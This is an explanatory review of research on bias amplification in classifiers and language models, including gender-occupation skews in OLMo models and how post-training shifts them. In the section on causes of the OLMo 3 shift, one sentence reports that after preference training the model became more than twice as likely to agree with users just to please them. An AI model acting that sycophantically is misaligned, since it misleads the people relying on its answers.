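Suppose 80% of the pictures in one group and 20% in another are positive, and a model labels 86% and 15% as positive. In the first group, the model predicts the positive label 6 points too often and the negative label 6 points too rarely. Both errors strengthen the existing link between group and label, so each contributes +0.06. The two errors in the second group contribute +0.05 each. BiasAmp is the average of the four contributions, 0.055. With two groups and two labels, it is always half the growth in the gap between the groups' positive rates, which here rose from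 60 points to 71.

Wang and Russakovsky then trained a network with cross-entropy to recognise objects and gender in COCO, masking the people in the images to varying degrees. BiasAmp from object to gender rose from 0.027 when the people were visible to 0.049 when they were completely masked. With less direct evidence of gender, the network relied more on the objects, as expected if uncertainty allows amplification.

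A model can have a BiasAmp of zero and still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky report values near zero for COMPAS at almost every threshold, despite its unequal false positive rates. (At ProPublica's cut-off the gap grew by 12 points, or 0.06 on this scale.) The measure also needs an existing imbalance to set its sign. *DPA* (2024) points out that no earlier measure could both tell amplification from dampening in a balanced dataset and separate the two directions.

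### Inverted images as an artificial group

Photographs of people make it hard to isolate the cause of amplification, because gender correlates with clothes, settings and much else. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups by turning some images into photographic negatives. They used three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and Fashion MNIST, which shows clothes. In each, they labelled a random half of the classes positive and the rest negative.

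The strength of the imbalance depends on a number ε between 0 and 0.5. Hall and colleagues inverted positive images with probability 0.5 − ε and negative ones with probability 0.5 + ε. At ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to the label. At ε = 0.3, 20% of the inverted images and 80% of the others are positive, and at ε = 0.5 inversion determines the label. The two groups are always about the same size, so the experiments test group-label imbalance without group-size imbalance.

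The classifiers were ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, trained with cross-entropy loss for 500 passes over the data. Wang and Russakovsky had found that BiasAmp can vary a lot between training runs with the same accuracy, so Hall and colleagues averaged most results over 20 random assignments of classes to labels.

When ε, the strength of the imbalance, was 0, the training data were balanced and the networks showed no amplification. At intermediate values they consistently amplified the imbalance, generally by more as ε rose, until ε approached its maximum of 0.5. At ε = 0.5 amplification is impossible, and the CIFAR-100 networks slightly dampened the imbalance, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

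**Capacity.** Hall and colleagues varied the depth, width and weight decay of a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that limits how closely a network can fit its data. In all three cases, amplification was lowest at medium capacity and rose towards either extreme. They suggest that a weak network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a very powerful one has room to use both inversion and the object's features, and so becomes more confident.

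Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, but amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. Accuracy also kept rising with depth and width after amplification had started to increase. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy may therefore accept more amplification than necessary. Checking for amplification requires knowing which group each image belongs to.

Above a certain training set size, more data reduced amplification. Networks trained on very small sets also showed less amplification, but their accuracy was poor. Hall and colleagues suggest that these networks learned accidental patterns in their few training images and missed the real imbalance.

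Amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence. Among high-capacity networks the two rose together, but among low-capacity ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose. Shrinking the training set made the networks steadily more overconfident, while amplification first rose and then fell. Overconfidence cannot be a direct cause here, because BiasAmp counts only final labels, and moving a probability from 0.8 to 0.95 does not change the label.

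**Stage of training.** With ε at 0.3, amplification was much stronger early in training, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. The networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the imbalance, such as inverted negatives, but took much longer to learn the exceptions.

Inversion is useful early in training because using it alone lowers the cross-entropy from 0.693, the loss of an even split, to 0.500. A network at this stage could predict a positive label with probability 0.8 for every normal image and 0.2 for every inverted one, matching the frequencies in both groups. Its final labels would still be positive for all normal images and negative for all inverted ones, which gives a BiasAmp of 0.2. The amplification comes from converting uncertain probabilities into hard labels, and the order in which the network learns features determines what is uncertain at each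 stage.

**Ease of recognising group and label.** To test whether the amplification depended on inversion being easy to see, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the label and the type of object the group. The networks then dampened the imbalance early in training, but most of this dampening later disappeared. They also blended two CIFAR-10 pictures, one showing the label and the other the group. The networks dampened the imbalance when the group picture was faint and increasingly amplified it as that picture became the more visible of the two.

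This last result matters most for applications. The experiments imply that amplification will occur when a person's sex is obvious in a picture and the label is subtle. They cover only two artificial groups and two labels, so they can't be used to estimate how large the amplification would be.

### Why training learns the majority's patterns first

Nearly all networks are trained by gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step. A theory of this method in *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason why networks learn exceptions slowly. The paper studies imbalance in group size and splits the average loss L into a part L₁ from the majority's examples and a part L₀ from the minority's. Both parts are divided by the total number of examples, so a small minority usually has little influence on each step.

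They compare two solutions. A "representative" predictor is a point where the slope of the whole loss is zero. A "stereotypical" predictor is a point where the slope of L₁ is zero, as if the minority did not exist. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Wherever the slope of L₁ is at most c, its curvature has a size of at least δ in every direction.
- The curvatures of both L₁ and L₀ change by at most M per unit of distance.
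- The slope and curvature of L₀ never exceed τ, which is smaller than c/2, δ/8 and δ²/(32M).

Every representative predictor then has exactly one stereotypical partner, and the distance between them satisfies

distance ≤ 4τ/δ.

For example, if δ and M are 1 and τ is 0.01, the two sets of weights lie within 0.04 of each other. They get closer as the minority's influence shrinks. Bachoc and colleagues also prove that lowering the whole loss lowers the majority's loss everywhere except within 2τ/δ of a stereotypical predictor. These small regions are the only places where training can improve predictions for the minority while making them worse for the majority.

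Two models with nearly the same weights can make very different predictions for the minority, and training can be slow to move from one to the other. Bachoc and colleagues trained a ResNet on a two-class image task, first on the majority alone and then on all the data, 3% of which came from the minority. In the second stage, the weights moved by only 0.6% of their total length, but this took an average of 469 passes through the data. For linear regression, they prove that cutting the remaining distance to 1% of its initial value takes at least 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) divided by the largest curvature of the loss.

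The calculation assumes an unlucky path that goes exactly through the stereotypical predictor. In one comparison, training along such a path took about 800 passes to reach 99% accuracy on the minority, compared with about 140 from a random start. The assumptions are also restrictive. Large networks often have directions in which the loss is almost flat, so δ may be close to zero and the bound of 4τ/δ very loose. Bachoc and colleagues reply that adding a small penalty on the weights almost always removes perfectly flat points, but it may add only a little curvature.

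They measured how much longer the minority took than the whole dataset to reach 90% training accuracy. In CIFAR-10, they kept only some of the pictures from one class.

| Network | 1% of the class kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million weights) | 450% longer | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 (11 million) | 292% longer | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101 (42 million) | 145% longer | 90% | 64% | 0% |

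The delay in learning was 45% for bluish satellite images and 416% for high-income women in the Adult data. Each group made up about 3% of the examples. High incomes are rarer among women in the Adult data, so if training stopped before the model learned to recognise high-income women, it would probably exaggerate the income gap between men and women.

Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but most of their evidence is training accuracy, which a network can raise by memorising a few rare examples without improving on new ones. Hall's networks also amplified more when they were very large, and the mislabelled cats showed that a network can copy wrong labels when trained for a long time.

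Other sources of bias do not depend on group size. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) found that gradient descent overweights weakly informative features when data are limited, and that removing these features reduced bias without harming accuracy. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) showed that, in a simplified regression model, amplification can occur even when each group supplies half the data.

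### Scoring the answers of English learners

The same concern arises when models grade schoolwork. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eighth-grade students' written answers to five California Science Test questions. For each question, human raters had scored about 200,000 answers as 0, 1 or 2, and about 30,000 of these came from students still learning English. Top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all answers. English learners are a minority and top scores are rarer among them, so the data have both a group-size imbalance and a group-label imbalance.

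To imitate a test with little data, the researchers trained on about 1,400 answers per question. They used BERT, an older language model, with cross-entropy, and repeated each experiment ten times. The gap in top scores between other students and English learners was larger in the model's scores than in the human ones for all five questions. The increase ranged from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points and averaged 1.19, which made the existing gaps 3.4% to 9.0% larger. (The study calls this increase BiasAmp, but Wang and Russakovsky's formula would give half as much.)

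Wang and colleagues then added 20 top-scoring answers by English learners to the training data for each question. They tried real answers, duplicates of existing ones, and paraphrases by the language model GPT-4o. In their own method, BRIDGE, GPT-4o rewrote the content of other students' top answers in the style of English learners, and a second model discarded rewrites that looked artificial. The table shows how much the gap grew, in percentage points.

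| Added answers | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Real | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Duplicates | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| BRIDGE | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

BRIDGE helped most on average, with little change in scoring accuracy, while duplicates and paraphrases made almost no difference. Every method failed on the fourth question. Results for the same question often varied as much between runs as between methods, so BRIDGE's lead over real answers is uncertain.

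The added answers also changed the imbalance in the training data. The training set for each question had only about 200 answers by English learners, so 20 more top scores would noticeably raise their top-score rate. A model that matched the new frequencies would give English learners more top scores even if it had not learned to judge their writing better. Adding duplicates changed the frequencies by the same amount but did not work, which suggests that new content mattered too.

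More minority examples help only if their labels are right. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that under-representation alone had no clear effect on fairness in its tests, but that adding examples from a disadvantaged group could do harm when some of their labels were unfairly negative. Even when the label bias was fairly weak, leaving the group out of the training data was sometimes better for its members. If human raters mark English learners too harshly, training a model on more of the learners' answers could teach it to do the same.

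## Gender and occupation from the training text to a base language model

Researchers need to know how often an imbalance occurs in the training text to tell whether a language model reproduces or amplifies it. Most companies keep that text secret, so studies of their models usually compare the outputs with labour statistics or with equal shares. But the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its model OLMo 7B together with Dolma, a mostly English collection of about three trillion tokens. It trained the model on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the links between gender and occupation in Dolma with those in the model's outputs.

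### Counting gendered words

The researchers listed 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each. They split the documents into sentences and looked for those that contained both the occupation and a gendered word. They used 15 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "wife", and 15 male ones.

They then gave the base model 23 unfinished sentences about each occupation. Thirteen were neutral ("On a typical day, the plumber"), five were flattering ("The highly capable plumber works") and five were unflattering ("The negligent plumber fails at"). They used four decoding settings: plain sampling at temperature 1, sampling at temperature 0.7, sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, and sampling from the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. They generated 50 responses for every combination of occupation, prompt and setting, and repeated the procedure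 with two tuned versions of the model. They counted a response as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if they were all male, and discarded responses with both kinds of word or neither.

In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The most female occupation was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

Thaler and colleagues measured the imbalance in each occupation as its distance from equal shares. With two genders, this is the gap between the female share and one half, so "homemaker" scores 0.848 − 0.5 = 0.348. An occupation with equal shares scores 0, and one that occurs only with men or only with women scores 0.5.

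| | Mean distance from equal shares | Average change in the female share, compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT (tuned) | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct (tuned further) | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The distance does not show the direction of an imbalance. Dolma and OLMo 7B Instruct both score 0.25, but most occupations lean towards men in Dolma and towards women in the Instruct model's outputs. An equal distance is therefore not evidence that a model reproduces the imbalance in its training data.

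### A general shift towards men

Thaler and colleagues describe the correlation between the corpus and the base model as strong, and conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its data. Readers can use their figures for 22 occupational sectors to check what grew. In construction, for example, the female share fell from 13% in the corpus to 7% in the base model, so the distance from an even gender split grew from 0.37 to 0.43.

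Converting all 22 sectors this way gives a correlation of about 0.97 between female shares in the corpus and in the base model. The correlation across individual occupations is probably lower, because sector averages smooth out differences between jobs. The average female share falls from 31% in the corpus to 25% in the model. A difference of 10 percentage points between two sectors in the corpus becomes about 11 points in the model.

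Most of the increase in distance therefore comes from the base model using male words more often in nearly every sector. Only a small part comes from a stronger link between gender and particular kinds of work, and in some cases that link weakened. The female share fell from 41% to 30% among healthcare practitioners, a larger drop than in construction, so the gap between the two sectors narrowed. This resembles the COCO classifier that predicted men too often overall, where a single threshold correction removed almost all of the amplification.

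### Reasons to doubt that the model amplified its data

The corpus figure is the share of female words in sentences that mention an occupation, while the model's figure depends on the probability of a female word after a particular prompt. A model could therefore match its training text perfectly and still produce different numbers. A general shift towards men would still be amplification if the two measurements were comparable, but here it could come from the difference in measurement.

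One reason is that a gendered word in the same sentence as an occupation often refers to someone else. "She called a plumber" counts as a female example for plumbers, although it doesn't mention the plumber's gender. After the prompt "On a typical day, the plumber", the next pronoun will usually refer to the plumber. Suppose that half the gendered words near "plumber" refer to the plumber and are female 4% of the time, while the other half refer to other people and are female 50% of the time. The female share in the corpus is then 27%, but a faithful model should produce a female pronoun after the prompt only 4% of the time. A similar mismatch between training captions and prompts accounts for much of the apparent amplification in an image generator.

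Some words on the list have other meanings. Many sentences containing "model", "conductor" or "driver" are not about a person's job, and any gendered words in them add noise to the corpus figure.

Discarding mixed texts could exaggerate the imbalance further. Suppose that each gendered word in a text has an independent 30% chance of being female. Among texts with one gendered word, 30% count as female. Among texts with two, 9% contain only female words and 49% only male ones, so the female share after discarding mixed texts is 16%. With three gendered words, it is 7%. The corpus counts came from single sentences, whereas the prompts were designed to produce long responses, which have room for more gendered words. This difference would make the model look more imbalanced than its data even if it were not, though the effect must be smaller in practice than in this example because several pronouns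 in one text often refer to the same person.

Decoding is another possible cause, since three of the four settings favour likely words. Thaler and colleagues tested this with a regression. Decoding setting and prompt type together explained only 2.2% of the variance in the base model's female share, and 2.7% and 0.7% in the two tuned models. In the version published in 2026, they therefore report amplification regardless of decoding setting or prompt type.

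The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the variance comes from differences between occupations, so factors that explain a small percentage of it can still shift the female share by several points. If the female share had a standard deviation of 20 points, for instance, factors that explained 2.2% of the variance would typically shift it by about 3 points. The regression also estimates an average change in the female share, so opposite changes cancel out. A temperature of 0.7 would lower a female share of 30% to 23% and raise one of 70% to 77%, making both occupations more imbalanced without changing the average.

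A better test would use passages from Dolma. Researchers could take passages about plumbers, cut each one just before the first word that shows the plumber's gender, and record the probabilities that the model gives to male and female words at that point. If a female word follows in 4% of the passages, a model that gives such words an average probability of 4% reproduces the imbalance, while one that gives them 2% amplifies it before any decoding. Sampling from the same passages under each decoding setting would show how much decoding adds. Ideally, the passages would come from a part of the corpus that the model had not trained on, to rule out memorised answers.

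The study is good evidence that the base model's ordering of occupations by gender follows that of its corpus, but until someone runs such a test, it is poor evidence about whether the model's probabilities are more extreme than the proportions in the text.

### The corpus and the workforce

Women made up about 47% of employed people in the United States in 2023. Their share was 47.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. Thaler and colleagues matched the occupations in their study with the bureau's 2023 figures and found that women are under-represented in Dolma compared with the workforce.

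The table gives a rough comparison by broad occupational group. The workforce shares are calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics totals. The other columns show the lowest and highest sector in each group, calculated from the distances in the study.

| Occupational group | Women among US workers, 2023 | Female share in Dolma | Female share in the base model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | 46% | 20% to 24% | 15% to 19% |
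| Professional | 57% | 18% to 41% | 12% to 33% |
| Service | 57% | 21% to 58% | 12% to 54% |
| Sales and office | 61% | 39% to 40% | 31% to 38% |

Part of the gap comes from how the two sources count. Labour statistics give more weight to jobs with more workers, so registered nurses have a large effect on the professional group. In the study, "nurse" is only one of 20 job titles for healthcare practitioners, alongside "neurosurgeon" and "cardiologist". The list also includes "waiter", "actor" and "headmaster" but not their female forms, which lowers the female share for those jobs. But these details are unlikely to explain the large gap in management and business, where the female share in the text is about half that in the workforce.

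People also write more about famous, historical and fictional figures than about typical workers, and fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are of women, according to earlier research that Thaler and colleagues cite.

A model can therefore match the gender proportions in its training text but misrepresent those in the workforce. Suppose that "she" makes up 24% of the pronouns for bankers in the text. A model that gave "she" a probability of 46%, to match the workforce, would have an average loss on these pronouns 0.10 higher than a model that gave it 24%.

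### The two tuned versions

The Allen Institute made the tuned versions by training the base model further. It trained OLMo 7B SFT on example answers to requests. OLMo 7B Instruct had the same training, followed by training on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely than the other.

Both tuned models, SFT and Instruct, changed the overall gender balance much more than they changed which jobs lean towards men. In architecture and engineering, the female share was 19% in the corpus and 12% in the base model, but about 70% in the Instruct model. In construction, the Instruct model's female share rose only to about a quarter. Thaler and colleagues found a moderate to low correlation between the tuned models and the corpus, and noted that manual jobs remained the most male. Of the three models, the SFT model came closest to equal shares, while the Instruct model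 overshot towards women.

They suggest that the new training data raised the female share, but they do not examine those data in depth in the 2024 version of their paper. The prompts may also have contributed. The base model continued a sentence about a plumber, whereas the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Such a request calls for an invented person, often with a name and a family, and a model may make that person female more or less often than it would use a female pronoun in the middle of a story. Giving all three models the same unfinished sentences would separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt. Researchers can also compare the stages of training in OLMo 3, a later model in the family.

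### How the associations form during training

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) had earlier tracked how gender associations develop in a much smaller model. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, trained on about 90 million words from English Wikipedia. The researchers saved copies of it during 40 passes over the text and examined its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

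A simple classifier could use the embeddings to tell female words such as "daughter" from male ones such as "son" with about 85% accuracy after one pass and about 93% after three. By the fourth pass, a single number in each embedding gave about 90% accuracy. This number mainly distinguished female words from all others, while the information about male words was spread across the rest of the embedding. The researchers connect this with the use of male words as a default in English, which would lead a model to predict a female word only when it has specific evidence for one. Such a default might help explain why OLMo leaned towards men after prompts with little context, but the two models are too different for this to be more than a suggestion.

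The researchers then measured how strongly 54 occupations leaned towards either gender in the embeddings. Early in the first pass, a word's frequency was the best predictor of a strong lean. "Nurse", which appears 783 times in the text, leaned female earlier than "receptionist", which appears 66 times. Later, frequency mattered less, and the correlation between the embeddings and US labour statistics rose to about 0.4.

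A direct count of gendered words near each occupation correlated at only 0.33 with the same statistics. With 54 occupations, the difference between 0.33 and 0.4 could be due to chance. Still, none of the simple counts fully explained the model's associations, and van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the model also learned from other patterns in the text. This is another reason not to treat Thaler's co-occurrence counts as the exact frequencies that OLMo was trained to match.

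They also tested whether the embeddings affected the model's behaviour by removing gender information from them in several rounds. Three rounds greatly reduced bias in a test of sentence similarity, with little harm to the model's predictions. But in the embeddings themselves, the first round reduced the female associations and slightly increased the male ones, so stopping there would have replaced one imbalance with another. Trhlík, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, propose small language models as an inexpensive way to develop methods for reducing bias during pre-training.

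### Confidence in gendered pronouns

Cross-entropy training adjusts the probability of each word, but Thaler and colleagues counted words in finished text, and van der Wal and colleagues mostly studied embeddings. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) measured pronoun probabilities directly in six open models, five of them base models. The sixth, DeepSeek-8B, is a version of Llama trained on a larger model's outputs.

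Each test sentence had a male and a female version. Human annotators marked which version fitted the stereotype, and a model was "correct" if it preferred the same one. The researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error (ECE). If a model is 80% confident in every answer but correct only 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.10.

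Because a single score could hide a difference between "he" and "she", the researchers introduced Gender-ECE, which calculates the error separately for answers where the model gave the male pronoun the higher probability and those where it gave the female pronoun the higher probability, then averages the two. The table shows the results for GenderLex, a set of sentences with the pronoun at the end.

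| Model | ECE | Gender-ECE | Error when the model preferred the male pronoun | Error when it preferred the female pronoun | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.106 | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.052 | 0.162 | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 72.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.081 | 0.217 | 60.5% |
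| Gemma-2-9B | 0.327 | 0.267 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 61.7% |

Most models had larger errors on WinoBias, a set of sentences with the pronoun in the middle, where ECE ranged from 0.154 for Falcon to 0.429 for Gemma. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a slightly higher error than the small one (0.216 against 0.193), while a larger Gemma had a lower error than the smaller one (0.366 against 0.429).

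These scores measure calibration against stereotypes, not against the training text. Suppose "he" follows in 85% of training sentences about plumbers. A model that matches its data gives "he" a probability of 0.85. The annotators would mark "he" as the stereotypical choice every time, so the model would be correct in 100% of cases with a confidence of 85%. Its ECE would be 0.15 even though it is perfectly calibrated on its training text. Neither a high score nor a low one therefore shows whether a model has matched the frequencies in its training data.

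Sabir and colleagues also grouped the sentences by the annotators' label instead of the model's preference. On WinoBias, Gemma's error was then 0.067 for sentences labelled male and 0.895 for those labelled female, and the other five models did much worse on the female sentences too. The researchers conclude that most of the models are less reliable for female pronouns.

This way of dividing the data exaggerates the problem, because it gives even a calibrated model a large error. If 70% of the labels are male and the sentences contain no clue to which ones, a model that always gives "he" a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. But its error is 0.30 on the sentences labelled male, where it is always right with 70% confidence, and 0.70 on those labelled female, where it is always wrong with the same confidence. Gemma's figures show that it confidently preferred "he" almost everywhere,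 since it agreed with the annotators on only 51% of the sentences. However, the difference between its two errors reflects that preference as well as any miscalibration.

The researchers corrected much of the miscalibration by fitting a curve to half of the WinoBias sentences and using it to adjust the models' confidence on the other half. This cut GPT-J's ECE from 0.148 to 0.045 and Gemma's from 0.429 to 0.025. Gemma's error fell so low because most of its adjusted probabilities were close to 50%, while its answers still matched the annotators' only 55% of the time.

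## How post-training moves a language model away from its data

The tuned versions of OLMo 7B wrote about women far more often than the base model did, but different prompts could explain part of the change. Researchers can study the change more closely in OLMo 3, a later model, because the Allen Institute published a copy of it after each stage of training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) used these copies to track the gender of the workers the model invented, from the base model to the finished assistant. The results are easier to understand with some knowledge of what each stage of training rewards.

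### The objective at each stage

The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the training of the assistant version:

- Pre-training minimises cross-entropy on trillions of tokens of general text, which rewards matching that text's frequencies.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises cross-entropy on about 2.2 million example answers, which also rewards matching frequencies, but those of the example answers.
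- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises a loss on about 260,000 pairs of answers, which falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the average score of the model's own answers to about 172,000 prompts, and nothing in this objective rewards matching frequencies.

DPO does match a frequency, but it is how often one kind of answer beats another, not how often each kind occurs. If raters compare two kinds of answer directly, the loss is lowest at

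new odds = old odds × (wins / losses)^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly the loss discourages changes from the starting model. Suppose that 40% of a model's stories about engineers have a female main character, and that these stories win 51% of comparisons with the rest. At a common β of 0.1, the best share rises to 50%. If they win 55% of comparisons, it rises to 83%.

Reinforcement learning can move a model further from its data. Suppose a judge gives stories about women an average score of 0.71 and stories about men 0.70. A model that writes about women with probability q, and about men otherwise, has an expected score of 0.70 + 0.01q, which is highest at q = 1. This score is linear in q, so even a small difference favours an extreme, just as minimising absolute error turned a 90% skew into certainty. If the two scores are equal, every q gives the same expected score, so the objective does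 not keep the share where earlier training left it.

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the optimum in that case as each answer's old probability times exp(reward/τ), rescaled to sum to 1, where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ at 0.01, the judge's slight preference would multiply the odds of a female character by 2.7 and raise a 40% share to 64%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards few outcomes, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. OLMo 3's developers left the penalty out. Real training stops well before any of these optimums, so the formulas give the direction of the pressure but not the size of the change.

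### Stories about workers from OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues prompted for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary, with and without a university education. The prompt stated the worker's gender in one setting but not in the other. They tested the seven-billion-parameter base model and the copies saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, each at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. This gave 9,600 stories per setting. A separate language model labelled each main character as male, female or neither. When the prompt stated the gender, the label matched it in 90.5% of the stories.

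When the prompt left the gender open, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For example, if the base model makes 40% of the characters in a job female, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 3.14 gives odds of 2.09, so the female share after reinforcement learning would be 68%. The table applies the three ratios to other starting shares.

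| Female share in the base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 40% | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 3.14 runs from 2.14 to 4.62, so the 68% could be anywhere from 59% to 75%. The intervals for the three stages also overlap heavily. Nearly three quarters of the total shift in log-odds had occurred by the end of SFT, and the evidence that DPO and reinforcement learning added to the shift is much weaker.

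A uniform shift in odds towards women has the same effect as a class weight. It moves jobs with few women closer to equal shares and jobs with many women further from them, so the same training can reduce one imbalance and increase another.

Occupations largely kept their order by share of female characters. Across all four stages, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If 70% of artists were women, about 95% of secretaries and 1.4% of carpenters would be. The regression behind these numbers applies the same post-training shift to every occupation's odds, so it cannot show that the order was stable. Better evidence comes from Gadhia and colleagues' plots of the female share for every job at each stage, where male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters.

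Temperature also affects the odds of a female character. By the study's estimate, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 cut those odds by about 60%, as one would expect if low temperatures exaggerate a lean towards women. Low temperatures also exaggerate differences between training stages. If a single word decided the character's gender, and SFT multiplied the odds of a female character by 1.5 in the model's own probabilities, the measured ratio would be 2.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.6 at 0.2. Three of the study's four temperatures were below 1, so the published ratios probably overstate how much the model's probabilities changed.

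### Possible causes of the shift

The largest change came between the base model and SFT, but the prompt also changed at that step. The base model received a first-person introduction ("I am thinking of someone who is a...") that ended with the opening words of a story, while the three later copies were told to write a story. Part of the ratio of 2.31 could therefore come from the wording. The three later copies all had the same prompts, so comparisons among them are not affected.

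Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the fine-tuning data. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% (2.41 million to 2.24 million), and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. They conclude that neither finding explains the shift.

However, overall counts are a poor test of what a model would learn from cross-entropy. The relevant frequency is how often the example answers feature a woman when a request calls for a worker without stating a gender. Suppose 10,000 of the 2.2 million examples were stories about such workers, each with 15 gendered words, and 70% of those words were female. A model that matched these stories would write mostly female characters, but the stories would add only 60,000 to the surplus of female words, about a third of its actual size. The labels for occupation mentions came from the users' requests, and fine-tuning usually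 computes the loss only on the answers, so a male skew in the requests is weak evidence of what the model learned to write.

The audit also left out some of the fine-tuning. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers started the assistant's SFT from a version of the model they had already fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning. Any effect of those examples would appear in the comparison between the base model and the SFT model.

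DPO could change the gender balance without anyone judging gender. In many of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. If the larger model wrote about women slightly more often, DPO would favour female characters along with better writing. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect on another trait. After DPO, OLMo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree with users to please them. Training only on the pairs from the larger and smaller models increased this tendency more than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Reinforcement learning could also have changed the gender balance, since a language model scored the answers to open-ended chat prompts.

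Another puzzle is that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned towards women. Its female share was above the US labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, whereas the OLMo 7B base model leaned towards men. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **Prompts.** OLMo 7B continued short unfinished sentences, while OLMo 3's prompt promised a personal story with details "for example: name, gender, ethnicity" and mentioned challenges the worker had faced. Text that begins this way may feature women more often.
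- **Training text.** OLMo 3 learned from a newer and larger collection. Gadhia and colleagues did not count genders in it, so their study cannot show whether the base model reproduced its data.
- **Measurement.** The OLMo 3 study used a classifier that could rely on names as well as gendered words.

The choice of 15 occupations matters less. The researchers deliberately included male-dominated jobs for which the base model tended to write female characters, but the lean also appeared in the longer list. Giving both base models the same prompts would test the first explanation directly. Counting the male and female characters in the SFT example stories would show whether the later shift was ordinary frequency matching.

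### Less variety and worse calibration

A shift towards women changes the average, but post-training can also reduce the spread of answers, which matters for any group that appears only occasionally. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this spread in the same OLMo 3 family. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning.

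The assistant version lost 38% of the base model's variety by the end of SFT, another 23% during DPO and 5% during reinforcement learning, which left it with 34%. A reasoning version lost 62% during SFT and 4% during DPO, then regained 4%. The reasoning version's fine-tuning answers came from only two other models. Cross-entropy training on such narrow examples favours narrow answers, so a large loss of variety at SFT can mean that the model is matching its new data well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target, whether the model starts with too little or too much.

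Reinforcement learning preserved 93% of the base model's variety on average when the developers applied it directly, without SFT or DPO. It preserved nearly all the variety in creative writing, which had no reward of its own. But judges preferred the resulting models' stories to the base model's only half the time. The finished assistant and reasoning models won more than 97% of such comparisons, even though their stories were similar to one another.

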